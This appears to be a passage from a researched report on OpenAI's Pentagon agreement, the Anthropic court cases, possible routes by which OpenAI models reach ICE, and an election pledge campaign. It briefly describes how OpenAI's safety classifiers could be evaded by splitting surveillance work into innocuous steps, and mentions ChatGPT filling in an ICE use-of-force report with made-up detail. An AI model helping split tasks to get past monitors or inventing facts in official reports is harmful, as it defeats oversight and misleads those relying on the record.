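As the coalition claimed, the contract allows for autonomous weapons, though only where Pentagon policy permits them. OpenAI's rule that its models run only in the cloud keeps them off the weapons themselves, as long as the company follows it.

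### Who can change the limits and who can check them

OpenAI presents its safeguards as layers that back each other up. They differ in who can remove them and who would notice a breach.

| Safeguard | Example in the agreement | Who can change it | Who can check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual ban | No deliberate tracking of Americans, even with bought data | OpenAI and the Pentagon, by joint amendment | The Pentagon; OpenAI as far as it can see the use |
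| Reference to law or policy | No independent direction of weapons where policy requires human control | Congress and the courts for law; the Pentagon alone for its own policy | Pentagon lawyers and inspectors, Congress, and courts if someone can sue |
| Technical control | Cloud-only deployment, with filters that OpenAI runs | OpenAI, unless unpublished terms restrict it | OpenAI, through staff with security clearances |

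The reference to policy looks like the weakest of these, since the Pentagon could loosen the directive without asking OpenAI. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not affect the limits. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for the weapons directive, but they ban directing weapons where policy "requires" human control without specifying the date of that policy. An unpublished part of the contract may fix the policies as they stand today, but that would still preserve a directive that already permits autonomous weapons.

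OpenAI could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke a contractual ban, but doing so could be risky. When Trump ordered agencies to phase out Claude, he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" unless it helped during the transition. Hegseth had already raised the possibility of legally compelling the company to supply Claude. OpenAI would have to expect similar treatment if it ended the agreement during a war.

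OpenAI's agreement differs from Anthropic's mainly in its technical controls. OpenAI says that it runs its own "safety stack", which includes filters called classifiers, and that this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. The court found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technologically nor see the military's requests to Claude.

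OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. That is plausible if one counts the layers of safeguards. But OpenAI's ban on autonomous weapons depends on what the law or Pentagon policy requires, unlike Anthropic's two prohibitions.

A classifier can also miss surveillance. It can flag a request to track phones home from a demonstration, but it may not be able to determine where a file of coordinates came from or whether the phones belong to Americans. An analyst could split the job into small steps, none of which looks like surveillance.

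The Pentagon's case against Anthropic makes OpenAI's claim of control surprising. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. The court found that Anthropic could do neither once the military had installed the model. OpenAI says it runs and updates filters on a system the military is using, which is closer to what Michael feared. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI with a power it would not allow Anthropic, or the agreement may restrict that power in a part the public has not seen.

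The Intercept obtained a contract document dated 27 February that includes a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The papers released so far on Google's and xAI's agreements have no such section, so OpenAI may have won something its rivals did not. But the heading alone does not show whether OpenAI oversees the military's use of the system or the Pentagon oversees OpenAI.

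In September OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all of the company's red lines. The published wording largely supports him on surveillance but not on weapons, though the unpublished parts may go further. An independent check would need someone outside both organizations with a security clearance and access to the usage logs, such as a congressional committee or the Pentagon's inspector general. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has announced such a check. The Pentagon planned a working group to discuss privacy and national security, but its members would be the Pentagon itself and the AI labs and cloud companies that supply it.

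### What the courts decided about Anthropic

No court has ruled on OpenAI's agreement. The lawsuits concern what the government may do to a supplier that insists on limits, which affects how hard OpenAI can bargain.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government relied on two laws. In California, it challenged the designation made under a 2010 law about sabotage of military systems, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth. In Washington, it challenged the Pentagon's use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

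The California judge, Rita Lin, sided with Anthropic from the start. But she wrote in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and find a supplier that would accept "all lawful uses". She declined to decide whether a company or the military should determine which uses are safe, which she considered a public policy question.

In August she ruled that the government had gone much further than changing suppliers. She found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk. An email from Michael, the Pentagon's own negotiator, hurt the government's case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei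 about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

The appeals court in Washington, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, four days before the rally, the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

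Both rulings can stand because they rest on different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors supply. Lin rejected the broader orders that cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and from contractors' unrelated business.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

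If the September ruling survives, suppliers will find it riskier to insist on limits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widened what can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors with less certainty. But in March, within days of punishing Anthropic, the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI on an explicit ban on tracking Americans, which suggests that suppliers can obtain limits. OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes" by then, and it asked for the ban as a clarification.

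### Known uses of OpenAI's models by the military

No public document or news report shows OpenAI's models choosing targets, guiding a weapon or monitoring Americans for the Pentagon. The Pentagon has not disclosed what the models do on its classified networks.

The closest evidence is the contract document of 27 February, which lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations around the world. It shows that the two sides planned for OpenAI's staff to work close to operations, but not whether any have gone or what they did there.

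The public record is more specific about Anthropic's model, Claude. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", even though Hegseth had just banned it. When Bloomberg News later asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says that people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

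The public learned of Claude's part in the war in Iran through the press. If the military had used OpenAI's models in a similar way and no reporter had found out, the public would not know, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence that it has not done so. OpenAI was also newer to classified work.

The documented uses are more ordinary. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that on 31 August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its list of approved AI tools for unclassified work. In November, OpenAI helped NATO operators build and deploy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, during an exercise. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also given the alliance access to its most advanced AI for cybersecurity.

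## ICE's use of OpenAI models

Much less evidence connects OpenAI to ICE than to the Pentagon. The coalition's press release said, in the present tense, that ICE screens recruits with a tool built on GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. ICE listed such a tool in January 2026. By mid-September, two weeks before the rally, ICE had retired an AI tool for screening résumés, almost certainly the same one. No direct contract between OpenAI and ICE is publicly known. The only other known use of an OpenAI product at ICE is an agent's use of ChatGPT to write a report.

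### The résumé tool in the federal inventory

Every federal agency must publish an annual AI use case inventory, a list of the AI systems it is developing, is using or has retired. President Trump introduced the requirement by executive order in 2020, and Congress later made it law. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, posted its 2025 inventory on 28 January 2026. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), the inventory listed 238 uses, 51 of them at ICE. The number of uses at ICE had nearly doubled in a year.

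One of ICE's entries was an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool". FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that ICE had begun using the tool that month and that it used GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates. FedScoop did not name a vendor. ICE may have bought the tool from a contractor or built it on a model rented through a cloud company.

DHS classed the tool as "high-impact", which under White House rules means its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a tool before deploying it, assess its impact, get an independent review and set up monitoring. ICE was still working on all four in January, although it had already begun using the tool. Agencies had until April to bring their high-impact tools into compliance or stop using them.

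*ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported on 14 September that ICE had recently retired several AI uses, including "an AI-assisted resume screening tool". The wording matches the title of the January entry. The source was probably DHS's July update to the inventory, since inventories also list retired uses. The article gave neither a date nor a reason for the retirement. ICE may have failed to finish the required checks by April. It may also have needed the tool less once its 2025 hiring drive was over.

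The claim about GPT-4 was accurate when campaigners first made it. Futurism reported in February that QuitGPT was citing ICE's recruitment tool as a reason to leave ChatGPT, and the inventory entry was then only weeks old. By 29 September, the claim that ICE was using the tool was out of date, unless ICE had two such tools and had retired the other one. The coalition could still have said that ICE had used an OpenAI model to score job applicants before finishing the required safety checks.

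The inventory is also weak evidence that ICE no longer uses any OpenAI model. In February 2025 the DHS inspector general found that the department had initially left out 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition system. Entries can also appear late. FedScoop reported that one version of the inventory listed ICE's translation service as pre-deployment, and the next listed it as deployed since June 2025. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, praised the detail in the new entry but was unhappy that ICE had used the service in immigration interviews for a year before the public inventory showed it.

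### The hiring error of 2025

In January 2026 NBC News, citing two anonymous law enforcement officials, reported that an AI tool had caused ICE to send new officers to field offices without proper training. DHS did not comment. Congress had told ICE to add 10,000 officers by the end of 2025, and the agency was offering signing bonuses of $50,000, according to Police1's *AI screening error led to ICE hires being deployed while undertrained*.

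ICE recruits who were former law enforcement officers took a four-week online course. All other recruits had to spend eight weeks at a federal academy in Georgia, where the lessons included immigration law and how to handle a gun, according to Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training*.

The tool was supposed to identify the former officers from their résumés, but it selected everyone whose résumé contained the word "officer". According to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, that included people who had only written that they hoped to become an ICE officer.

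Suppose a man has spent six years as a compliance officer at a bank in Ohio, checking that loan files follow the rules. He has never carried a gun or arrested anyone, but the tool finds "officer" in his job title and puts him in the group for former police. He takes the four-week course at home and reports to a field office, instead of first spending eight weeks at the academy in Georgia as he should have. Later, ICE employees check new hires' résumés by hand, notice that he worked at a bank, and send him to the academy.

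He probably would not have gone straight from the online course to making arrests, because both officials said field offices give new officers more training before sending them out. The officials did not know how many recruits had been improperly trained or how many of those had begun making arrests. But the tool had marked most new applicants as former law enforcement officers, so the number could be large. ICE discovered the problem in mid-fall, more than a month into the hiring drive.

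FedScoop could not establish whether this was the GPT-4 tool. The evidence suggests it was not. ICE found the error in the fall of 2025, but the inventory lists the GPT-4 tool as starting in January 2026. The faulty tool sorted recruits between two courses, while the GPT-4 tool scored candidates. The mistake also looks like the result of a simple keyword search. GPT-4 can easily tell a bank's compliance officer from a police officer, though it could make the same mistake if it were instructed to look for the word "officer".

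None of this is conclusive, because inventory dates can be wrong and ICE could have tried the GPT-4 tool months before listing it. But nobody has published evidence that OpenAI's model caused the error.

### How a model reaches an agency

OpenAI could have signed a contract with ICE, as it did with the Pentagon. No such contract is known, but one may exist, since almost nobody noticed the Cyber Command contract that Poulson described. In 2024, under President Biden, ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), announced AI pilot projects in partnership with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects*. One was to help train officers at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for residence and citizenship and is separate from ICE.

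ICE could also be using OpenAI's models through software it buys from contractors. DHS's January inventory listed three new ICE tools from Palantir, a data-analysis company. One sorts the tips that ICE receives, using "commercially available large language models", the type of AI behind ChatGPT. FedScoop's report on the inventory did not name the models. Palantir's software can work with models from several developers, including OpenAI, but no public evidence shows that the tip-sorting tool uses an OpenAI model.

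Another Palantir tool, ELITE, helps deportation officers extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. DHS decided that ELITE was not high-impact because it produces only address data, which is not the principal basis for any decision. That reasoning is hard to accept, because officers need an address before they can arrest someone at home, and the tool's full name includes "Targeting for Enforcement". An OpenAI model inside such a product would be much more directly involved in deportations than one that scores job applicants.

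Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, to customers including government agencies. An agency that gets a model this way contracts with Microsoft. ICE built its translation service with Azure, but Microsoft also has its own translation models, so the service is not evidence that ICE uses OpenAI's models.

Some uses of OpenAI's models require no purchase by ICE. According to Gizmodo, at least one ICE agent used ChatGPT to compile a use-of-force report, giving it little information and letting it make up the rest. MeriTalk's *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception* reports that DHS prohibits most of its employees from using ChatGPT but made an exception for the head of its cybersecurity agency. OpenAI has also published some models that anyone can download, and ICE could run one on its own servers without telling the company.

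### Government-wide access through OneGov

ICE could also get OpenAI's models through OneGov, the purchasing program of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government. GSA (2025) announced the first OneGov deal with OpenAI in August 2025. The deal gave each agency ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, for $1. According to the *OpenAI Federal Government Purchase Guide* from Carahsoft, a company that resells software to the government, the offer was open to any federal department, agency or office until 30 September 2026, the day after the rally.

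OpenAI and GSA announced the replacement on 10 September. It took effect on 1 October and runs until the end of 2028. Agencies now pay for what they use, at half price, with no access fee, minimum order or commitment to spend. According to GSA, they can order from OpenAI, from resellers or through cloud marketplaces. The offer extends to Congress, the federal courts, and state, local and tribal governments. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also waiving a $15 monthly license fee per user.

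The price depends on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If ICE scored 100,000 résumés at 2,000 tokens each, including the instructions and the score, it would use 200 million tokens. At a hypothetical list price of $5 per million tokens, the job would cost $1,000, or $500 after the discount. Agencies generally do not have to report purchases that small individually in the public procurement database. ICE could therefore run a tool like the one it retired without a publicly visible contract, and the public would have to rely on the inventory to learn of it.

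The published terms do not exclude ICE, but no public document shows that ICE or DHS has ordered under either deal. OpenAI said more than a million government employees already had ChatGPT under existing agreements, a figure that does not show which agencies they work for. The DHS ban on ChatGPT suggests that few of them were at ICE, and DHS has its own chatbot, DHSChat. But a ban on employees using ChatGPT would not necessarily stop ICE from ordering a model to run inside its own software.

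### STELLA and the department's own rules

ICE's planned AI platform matters more for the coalition's demand than the retired résumé tool does. ICE described the platform, called STELLA (Secure Technology Environment for Large Language Agents), in reply to a public records request from FedScoop, the news site where Wilkinson works. STELLA would give ICE's developers access to large language models inside the agency's own cloud, with shared tools for building and testing new uses and for logging what the models do. Developers could also experiment with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question. For example, an ICE team could have a model answer questions from case files.

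ICE had planned a first release for the summer of 2026, but the July inventory listed the platform as not yet deployed. ICE wrote in its reply on 13 September that "the architecture and models to be used are still being finalized". It did not disclose which outside AI companies had taken part, how accurate the system was, or what ICE data had been used to train it.

If ICE chooses an OpenAI model for STELLA, every team that builds on the platform could use it for hiring, investigations or deportations. ICE said it might update STELLA's inventory entry or add new entries as teams begin to build. Outsiders would depend on ICE to report each use and name the model used.

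The rules on how ICE may use such tools come mainly from DHS, which has made them easier to waive. A new version of the department's AI directive took effect in September, and DHS released it quietly the next month. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the directive still forbids improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals, but lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans. Bowman objected that the department's privacy and civil rights offices do not have to review a waiver, that DHS need not tell Congress or the public about it, and that it can last indefinitely.

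A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". Read strictly, that would prevent a waiver from lifting the White House's testing requirements for high-impact tools, because they are government-wide policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expected that any competent chief AI officer could explain away such conflicts. DHS can also avoid the testing requirements without a waiver by deciding that a tool is not high-impact. It did so in January for 46 active uses, including ELITE, that the White House rules presume to be high-impact.

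The limit on domestic law enforcement in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon would not fill the gap, because it does not bind DHS.

### What "stop contracting with ICE" would require

If OpenAI promised only not to sign contracts with ICE, it would probably give up nothing, since it has no known contract with the agency. To keep ICE from using its models, OpenAI would also have to act on each of the other routes by which they could reach the agency.

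| Route | What is known at ICE | What OpenAI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | None known | Refuse to sign one |
| Contractor's product | Palantir's tip tool uses unnamed commercial models | Forbid customers to supply its models to ICE, and check that they comply |
| Cloud company | Translation service developed with Azure, model not named | Get Microsoft and other cloud sellers to refuse ICE |
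| OneGov | Eligible, with no known orders | Get GSA to exclude ICE, or leave the deal |
| Employee's own account | One agent's use-of-force report | Ban official use by ICE staff and close accounts it can identify |
| Downloaded model | None known | Nothing for models already published; stop publishing new ones |

OpenAI could block the first few of these uses under an existing rule. Its usage policies of November 2026 require its approval for law enforcement uses, so it could announce that it will not approve any for ICE. But screening job applicants is arguably personnel work, and ICE could claim that a new résumé tool needed no approval. A ban that covered such tools would have to name the agency, or immigration enforcement and everything that supports it.

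OpenAI would have difficulty enforcing the ban on contractors. If Palantir bought access directly from OpenAI, OpenAI might see text that looked like immigration tips and could ask about it. But it might see none of that text if Palantir used the same model through a cloud company. OpenAI would have to rely on customers' promises, backed by the threat of cutting them off.

OneGov would be the hardest route for OpenAI to close on its own. The GSA schedule, the catalogue through which agencies can order, normally requires sellers to accept orders from any executive branch agency, including ICE. OpenAI would therefore have to persuade the Trump administration to exempt it from serving the agency at the center of the president's immigration policy. It has a reason not to ask for that exemption, given how the administration treated Anthropic after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise,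 OpenAI would have to leave OneGov and stop selling to civilian agencies under the deal, which goes well beyond the coalition's demand.

The coalition could first make an easier demand, that OpenAI disclose whether its models reach ICE and through whom. OpenAI knows its direct customers and could ask its resellers about theirs. The answer would show whether ICE has any current use of the models to stop.

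### What Altman has said about ICE

Altman's best-known comments on ICE date from January 2026. An ICE agent killed Renee Good in Minneapolis that month, and on the 24th immigration agents there shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. Both were US citizens. Within days of Pretti's death, Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff on Slack, "What's happening with ICE is going too far." The New York Times obtained the message, and *Sam Altman reportedly says ICE ‘is going too far’ while praising Trump* (Munis, 2026) gives a longer account of it.

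Altman objected to how ICE was behaving but not to deportation as such. He saw "a big difference between deporting violent criminals and what's happening now". He called Trump "a very strong leader" and hoped the president would unite the country. He told employees that OpenAI would not make many "performative statements" about politics. In replies to his message, he said he had spoken with administration officials that Monday, as he had in the fall, to try to persuade Trump against a large immigration operation in San Francisco.

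According to People of Color in Tech (2026), more than 450 workers at technology companies, some of them at OpenAI, had already signed a letter urging their chief executives to cancel all contracts with ICE. The published parts of Altman's message contain no promise about contracts or about ICE's use of OpenAI's models. The same week, DHS posted the inventory that listed the GPT-4 tool. Altman may not have known about the tool when he wrote the message, and no public comment on it from him or OpenAI has surfaced since.

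Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more specific that week, telling NBC News that his company had "no current contracts with ICE". OpenAI may have none either. But the lack of a direct contract would not rule out Palantir's tip tool running on either company's model.

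## The Businesses for Democracy Pledge

The coalition held its rally five weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and its third demand was that Altman sign the Businesses for Democracy Pledge. The fullest public text is a version for Minnesota companies. Signatories promise to explain to employees how to vote, to oppose obstacles to voting, and to resist any attempt to stop the count or keep a winner out of office, including by closing their businesses. No large company is publicly known to have signed. OpenAI's own work on the midterms mostly concerned its products rather than the public stands the pledge requires.

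### From Minnesota to San Francisco

Tending the Soil, an alliance of Minnesota labor and community groups, hosts the pledge in ten languages and names no author. The pledge very probably began in Minnesota, since its first commitment refers to "Minnesota's nation-leading civic engagement". A letter-writing campaign, *Tell Corporate Leaders in MN*, asked more than 60 of the state's corporate leaders to sign. Its sponsors, ICE Out MN and The Labor Force, counted 108,569 letters. If they counted a message sent to several leaders as several letters, fewer than 2,000 people could have produced that total.

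The pledge's organizers modeled it on the business response to a federal immigration crackdown in Minneapolis in January. More than 700 businesses closed for a day in protest, according to Fortune (2026), and immigration agents killed Alex Pretti the next day. That Sunday, more than 60 chief executives, including those of Target and UnitedHealth, published a letter asking local, state and federal officials to work together, as Anderson reported for the Associated Press. The organizers cite this letter as proof that when corporations speak out, "Trump listens".

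That is weak evidence, because the letter appeared amid mass protests, lawsuits and anger over two killings, and nobody can isolate its effect. It also asked for very little. Indivisible, a progressive activist network, dismissed it as "thoughts and prayers". The executives were slow to act, too. The Star Tribune reported that pressure on them had been building for weeks, and the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce said Pretti's death made the matter urgent.

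May Day Strong, a national coalition of more than 600 labor and community organizations, took the pledge beyond Minnesota. *Activists converge on Twin Cities to unite on defending democracy* (Gruenberg, 2026) reports that thousands of activists met in Minneapolis and St. Paul in late August to plan how to defend democracy. The idea for the pledge may have spread at that meeting. *May Day Strong coalition pressures corporations to defend voting rights* (Harrison, 2026) reports that on 29 September, the day of the OpenAI rally, the coalition sent letters asking JPMorgan Chase, Amazon, Target, Palantir and other large companies to sign.

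A week of protests followed in October. People's World's *RAPID RESPONSE* (2026) listed more than a dozen, including one in San Francisco aimed at Palantir and the utility PG&E. It did not name OpenAI as a target, so the Bay Area coalition probably added the demand on Altman on its own.

It is unclear whether Altman was supposed to accept the Minnesota terms. People's World summarized the national pledge in the same three parts, but in its summary companies only "refuse to stay quiet" if ballots go uncounted or winners go unseated, with no mention of closing a business. No separate San Francisco text has surfaced. The demand on Altman certainly included speaking out, and it may have included shutting OpenAI.

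### The three commitments

The easiest commitment is to give all employees information about their rights as voters, how to register and other ways to take part. An email and a page on the company's internal website would be enough. Many employers already accept the idea. Zemke's *Voting Is a Minnesota Business Issue* (2026), published that September in a Minnesota business magazine, argues for it.

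Next, the company promises to publicly oppose "any efforts that would prevent or create obstacles to people voting" and to rally other businesses against them through trade associations and business councils. Read literally, the word "any" would oblige a signatory to speak out against every state law that shortens early voting or tightens identification rules.

The last commitment applies after the election. If anyone tries to prevent the counting of votes or the seating of "duly elected candidates", the company will publicly oppose the attempt, "including closing our business in defense of the will of the people".

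The text gives several examples of what signatories should oppose:

- The SAVE Act, a bill that would make people show documents proving their citizenship, such as a passport or birth certificate, when they register for federal elections. Supporters say it would keep noncitizens, who are already barred from voting in those elections, off the rolls. Opponents say that millions of eligible citizens don't have the papers at hand.
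- Intimidation by armed law enforcement. Harrison reported that Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, had said immigration agents could enter polling places to "serve warrants". Federal law forbids officials to station armed agents at the polls, but voters may stay away if they merely expect them.
- A federal takeover of elections. The Constitution leaves the running of elections to the states, subject to laws that Congress passes. In a takeover, federal officials would control the voter rolls, the ballots or the count. By October the Justice Department had sued 30 states and Washington, D.C., for refusing to hand over their rolls.
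- Any other law, order or administrative act that keeps people from voting or officials from counting eligible ballots. Texas, for example, had used a federal citizenship database that wrongly flagged hundreds of citizens as noncitizens.

### If the House refuses to seat a certified winner

Suppose a candidate wins a seat in the House of Representatives by 900 votes. The state recounts the ballots and certifies her victory. When the new House meets in January, the majority votes not to seat her while it investigates a claim that noncitizens voted.

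A signatory of the Minnesota text would have to condemn the decision publicly, press its trade associations to do the same, and close. The text does not specify when the company must close, who decides this, or how long the closure must last, so a company that closed for one day could reasonably claim to have kept the pledge.

The signatory would also have to decide whether the candidate was "duly elected". The Constitution makes each chamber of Congress the judge of its own members' elections. In 1985 the House's Democratic majority used that power to refuse to seat Rick McIntyre, a Republican whom Indiana had certified as the winner. The House ran its own recount, which put his Democratic opponent ahead by four votes, and seated the opponent. Republicans called it theft, and Democrats said they were correcting a bad count. A company bound by the pledge would have had to decide which party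 was right to know whether it had to close.

Businesses that have closed in protest mostly sell things customers can wait a day to buy, such as ice cream. In 2019, Ben & Jerry's, Lush, Patagonia and Seventh Generation promised to close for a day to support a climate strike, according to Common Dreams (2019).

OpenAI's models run inside other companies' products. If OpenAI shut them all off over a disputed House seat, a clinic that uses one to write up patients' visits would lose it despite having no part in the dispute. Government customers would lose access too, which would make the Pentagon's fear that a supplier could disable its AI during an operation look reasonable.

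OpenAI could close partially. It could shut its offices and leave the servers running, though few outsiders would notice. It could also suspend the free version of ChatGPT for a day and show users a message explaining why, while keeping paid services running. That would reach a huge audience and do much less damage than a full shutdown, but many people would object to an AI company using its product to take sides in a dispute over who won an election.

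### Whether companies should sign

The strongest reason to sign before an election is that officials certify results within days or weeks, and a company that starts consulting its lawyers after a crisis begins will probably speak too late. John Fees, who runs an insurance company in Phoenix, told Marketplace (2026) that Arizona business leaders were more or less silent when Trump's supporters tried to reverse the state's 2020 result. "Lies travel faster than the truth," he said. The founder of Leadership Now, a business coalition, warned that silence could speed a slide into autocracy (Kim, 2026, *Businesses Should Step Up to Defend Democracy*).

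Signing together also gives signers some protection, since a government can punish one critic more easily than sixty. But the first large company to sign doesn't have that protection, and OpenAI would have been conspicuous.

OpenAI also had more to lose than most companies, because the government is both its customer and its regulator. Anthropic won its free-speech case in California, but another court let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. OpenAI could expect to win a similar case and still lose the government's business.

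OpenAI has a stronger case than a shoe company for refusing to sign the pledge on grounds of neutrality, because people ask ChatGPT how to vote and who won elections. The pledge calls the SAVE Act, a Republican bill, an "anti-voter" effort. May Day Strong, the pledge's national promoter, also campaigns to tax the rich and uses the slogan "No ICE. No war." Conservatives who saw Altman's name on the pledge might trust ChatGPT's answers about elections less. The political donations of OpenAI's president already weaken the company's claim to neutrality, but they are not a reason to give up on neutrality.

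This objection applies more to some parts of the text than to others. A company can insist that officials count every eligible ballot and seat the winner, regardless of party, without taking a position on how people should register. OpenAI could have published its own commitment of that kind.

The Minnesota text of the pledge also sets no deadline, names nobody to monitor compliance and provides no penalty for breaking it. Raw Story's *Revealed* reported that corporations had broken a similar promise, made after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, not to fund politicians who denied the 2020 election result. A public signature would still give employees and campaigners a specific commitment to quote back to the company, which they don't have now.

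### Milder commitments

Other groups asked businesses for less. The Civic Alliance, a nonpartisan coalition, has its members support accessible voting and encourage employees and customers to take part. The May *Civil Rights Advocates Letter to Business Leaders*, from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and 52 other organizations, including the SEIU, asked companies to condemn attacks on the Voting Rights Act and report their political spending. Marketplace described two efforts by business leaders themselves: a questionnaire for candidates in Arizona and a phone tree in Wisconsin.

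| Effort | What a business would do | If someone disputes a result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses for Democracy Pledge (Minnesota text) | Inform staff; publicly oppose obstacles to voting | Oppose efforts to block the count or the winner, including by closing |
| Civic Alliance | Encourage staff and customers to vote | No stated duty |
| Leadership Conference letter | Make a statement, attend a national meeting, report political spending | No stated duty |
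| Arizona questionnaire | Ask candidates to promise to accept the result after legitimate appeals | Candidates who agreed have a promise to keep |
| Wisconsin phone tree | Join a list of about 50 business leaders | Call politicians they know and urge them to certify |

The phone tree is the most practical of these. It prepares for the same emergency as the pledge, and business leaders can use it without closing anything or endorsing a campaign. It relies on private influence, though, so the public could not tell whether anyone had made the calls.

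Amazon and Target are on the Civic Alliance's member list, but May Day Strong still asked both to sign the stronger pledge, so it evidently did not think encouraging people to vote was enough. OpenAI is not on the list, but its absence means little because most of the list probably predates ChatGPT. The list still includes Facebook and Verizon Media under those names, which the companies dropped years ago.

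### Who signed

Neither Tending the Soil nor May Day Strong has published a list of signatories with the pledge. Some small businesses may have signed. Target's incoming chief executive had signed the January letter, but the company had apparently not signed the pledge by 3 October, when marchers in Minneapolis were still calling on it to act.

The lack of announcements suggests that few or no large companies signed the pledge, since any that did would have had a reason to announce it, and the campaign would have had an even better one. The introduction to Convergence's *Demand Democracy Defense w/ May Day Strong* (2026), an interview with two of the organizers published just before the election, lists the companies under pressure but mentions none that had agreed.

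No public answer from OpenAI or Altman about the pledge has surfaced either.

### OpenAI's measures for the midterms

In late October OpenAI opened an Election Operations Center, which reporters called a war room. It brought together several of the company's teams to watch for misuse of its products and respond quickly, and OpenAI planned to run it until officials had counted all the votes. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that the center was also meant to stop the company's models from acting in a "rogue way".

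WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) described the main measures. OpenAI worked with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that provides voting information, and with the Associated Press, whose race calls ChatGPT used to report winners. It also restricted images, so a user who asked for a photorealistic picture of something like long lines at a polling place would get a cartoon instead.

The cartoon rule is clever because it lets people illustrate a point about voting while making the picture useless as fake evidence. A realistic fake of a three-hour line in Phoenix might persuade someone to stay home, but a cartoon probably would not. The rule does nothing about images from other companies' tools or false claims in plain text.

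Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, said the center built on years of work. *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) called the center an old playbook because social media companies had run similar operations in earlier elections. OpenAI has not published figures on how much misuse the center found or stopped, so its effect is unknown.

OpenAI went further than the pledge in one respect, because ChatGPT could give voting information to anyone who asked, while the pledge requires a company to inform only its employees. But the center policed OpenAI's own products, and the published descriptions did not commit the company to criticizing officials who blocked voters or rejected a result. Joining the Civic Alliance would have been an easy compromise, especially since Democracy Works co-founded it.

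### What happened in the election

Some of the situations the pledge covers arose before the polls closed. Marketplace reported that the Trump administration had challenged the result of Alaska's Senate race in advance and demanded that California set aside 20,000 ballots. An appeals court rejected the demand. The pledge would have required signatories to oppose the demand publicly, since setting ballots aside could keep officials from counting them.

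*OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026) described the outcome as a landslide for Democrats. Closing a business would have been harder to justify after such a result, because wide margins leave fewer results worth contesting. After the vote, May Day Strong put the slogan "We Made the Election Too Big to Rig" at the top of its website. The organization had spent months preparing for a stolen election and probably would not have chosen that slogan if it believed one had taken place, though the slogan does not show that the campaign affected the outcome.

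The part of the pledge about seating winners remained untested in early December, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

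## Political donations by OpenAI's president and the industry's super PAC

The coalition asked Altman to sign a pledge on elections and attacked the election spending of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It cited the $25 million that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump, and the $25 million they gave to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry. Federal filings confirm both donations. The coalition also said Leading the Future had more than $140 million, but the super PAC had only about a quarter of that in hand.

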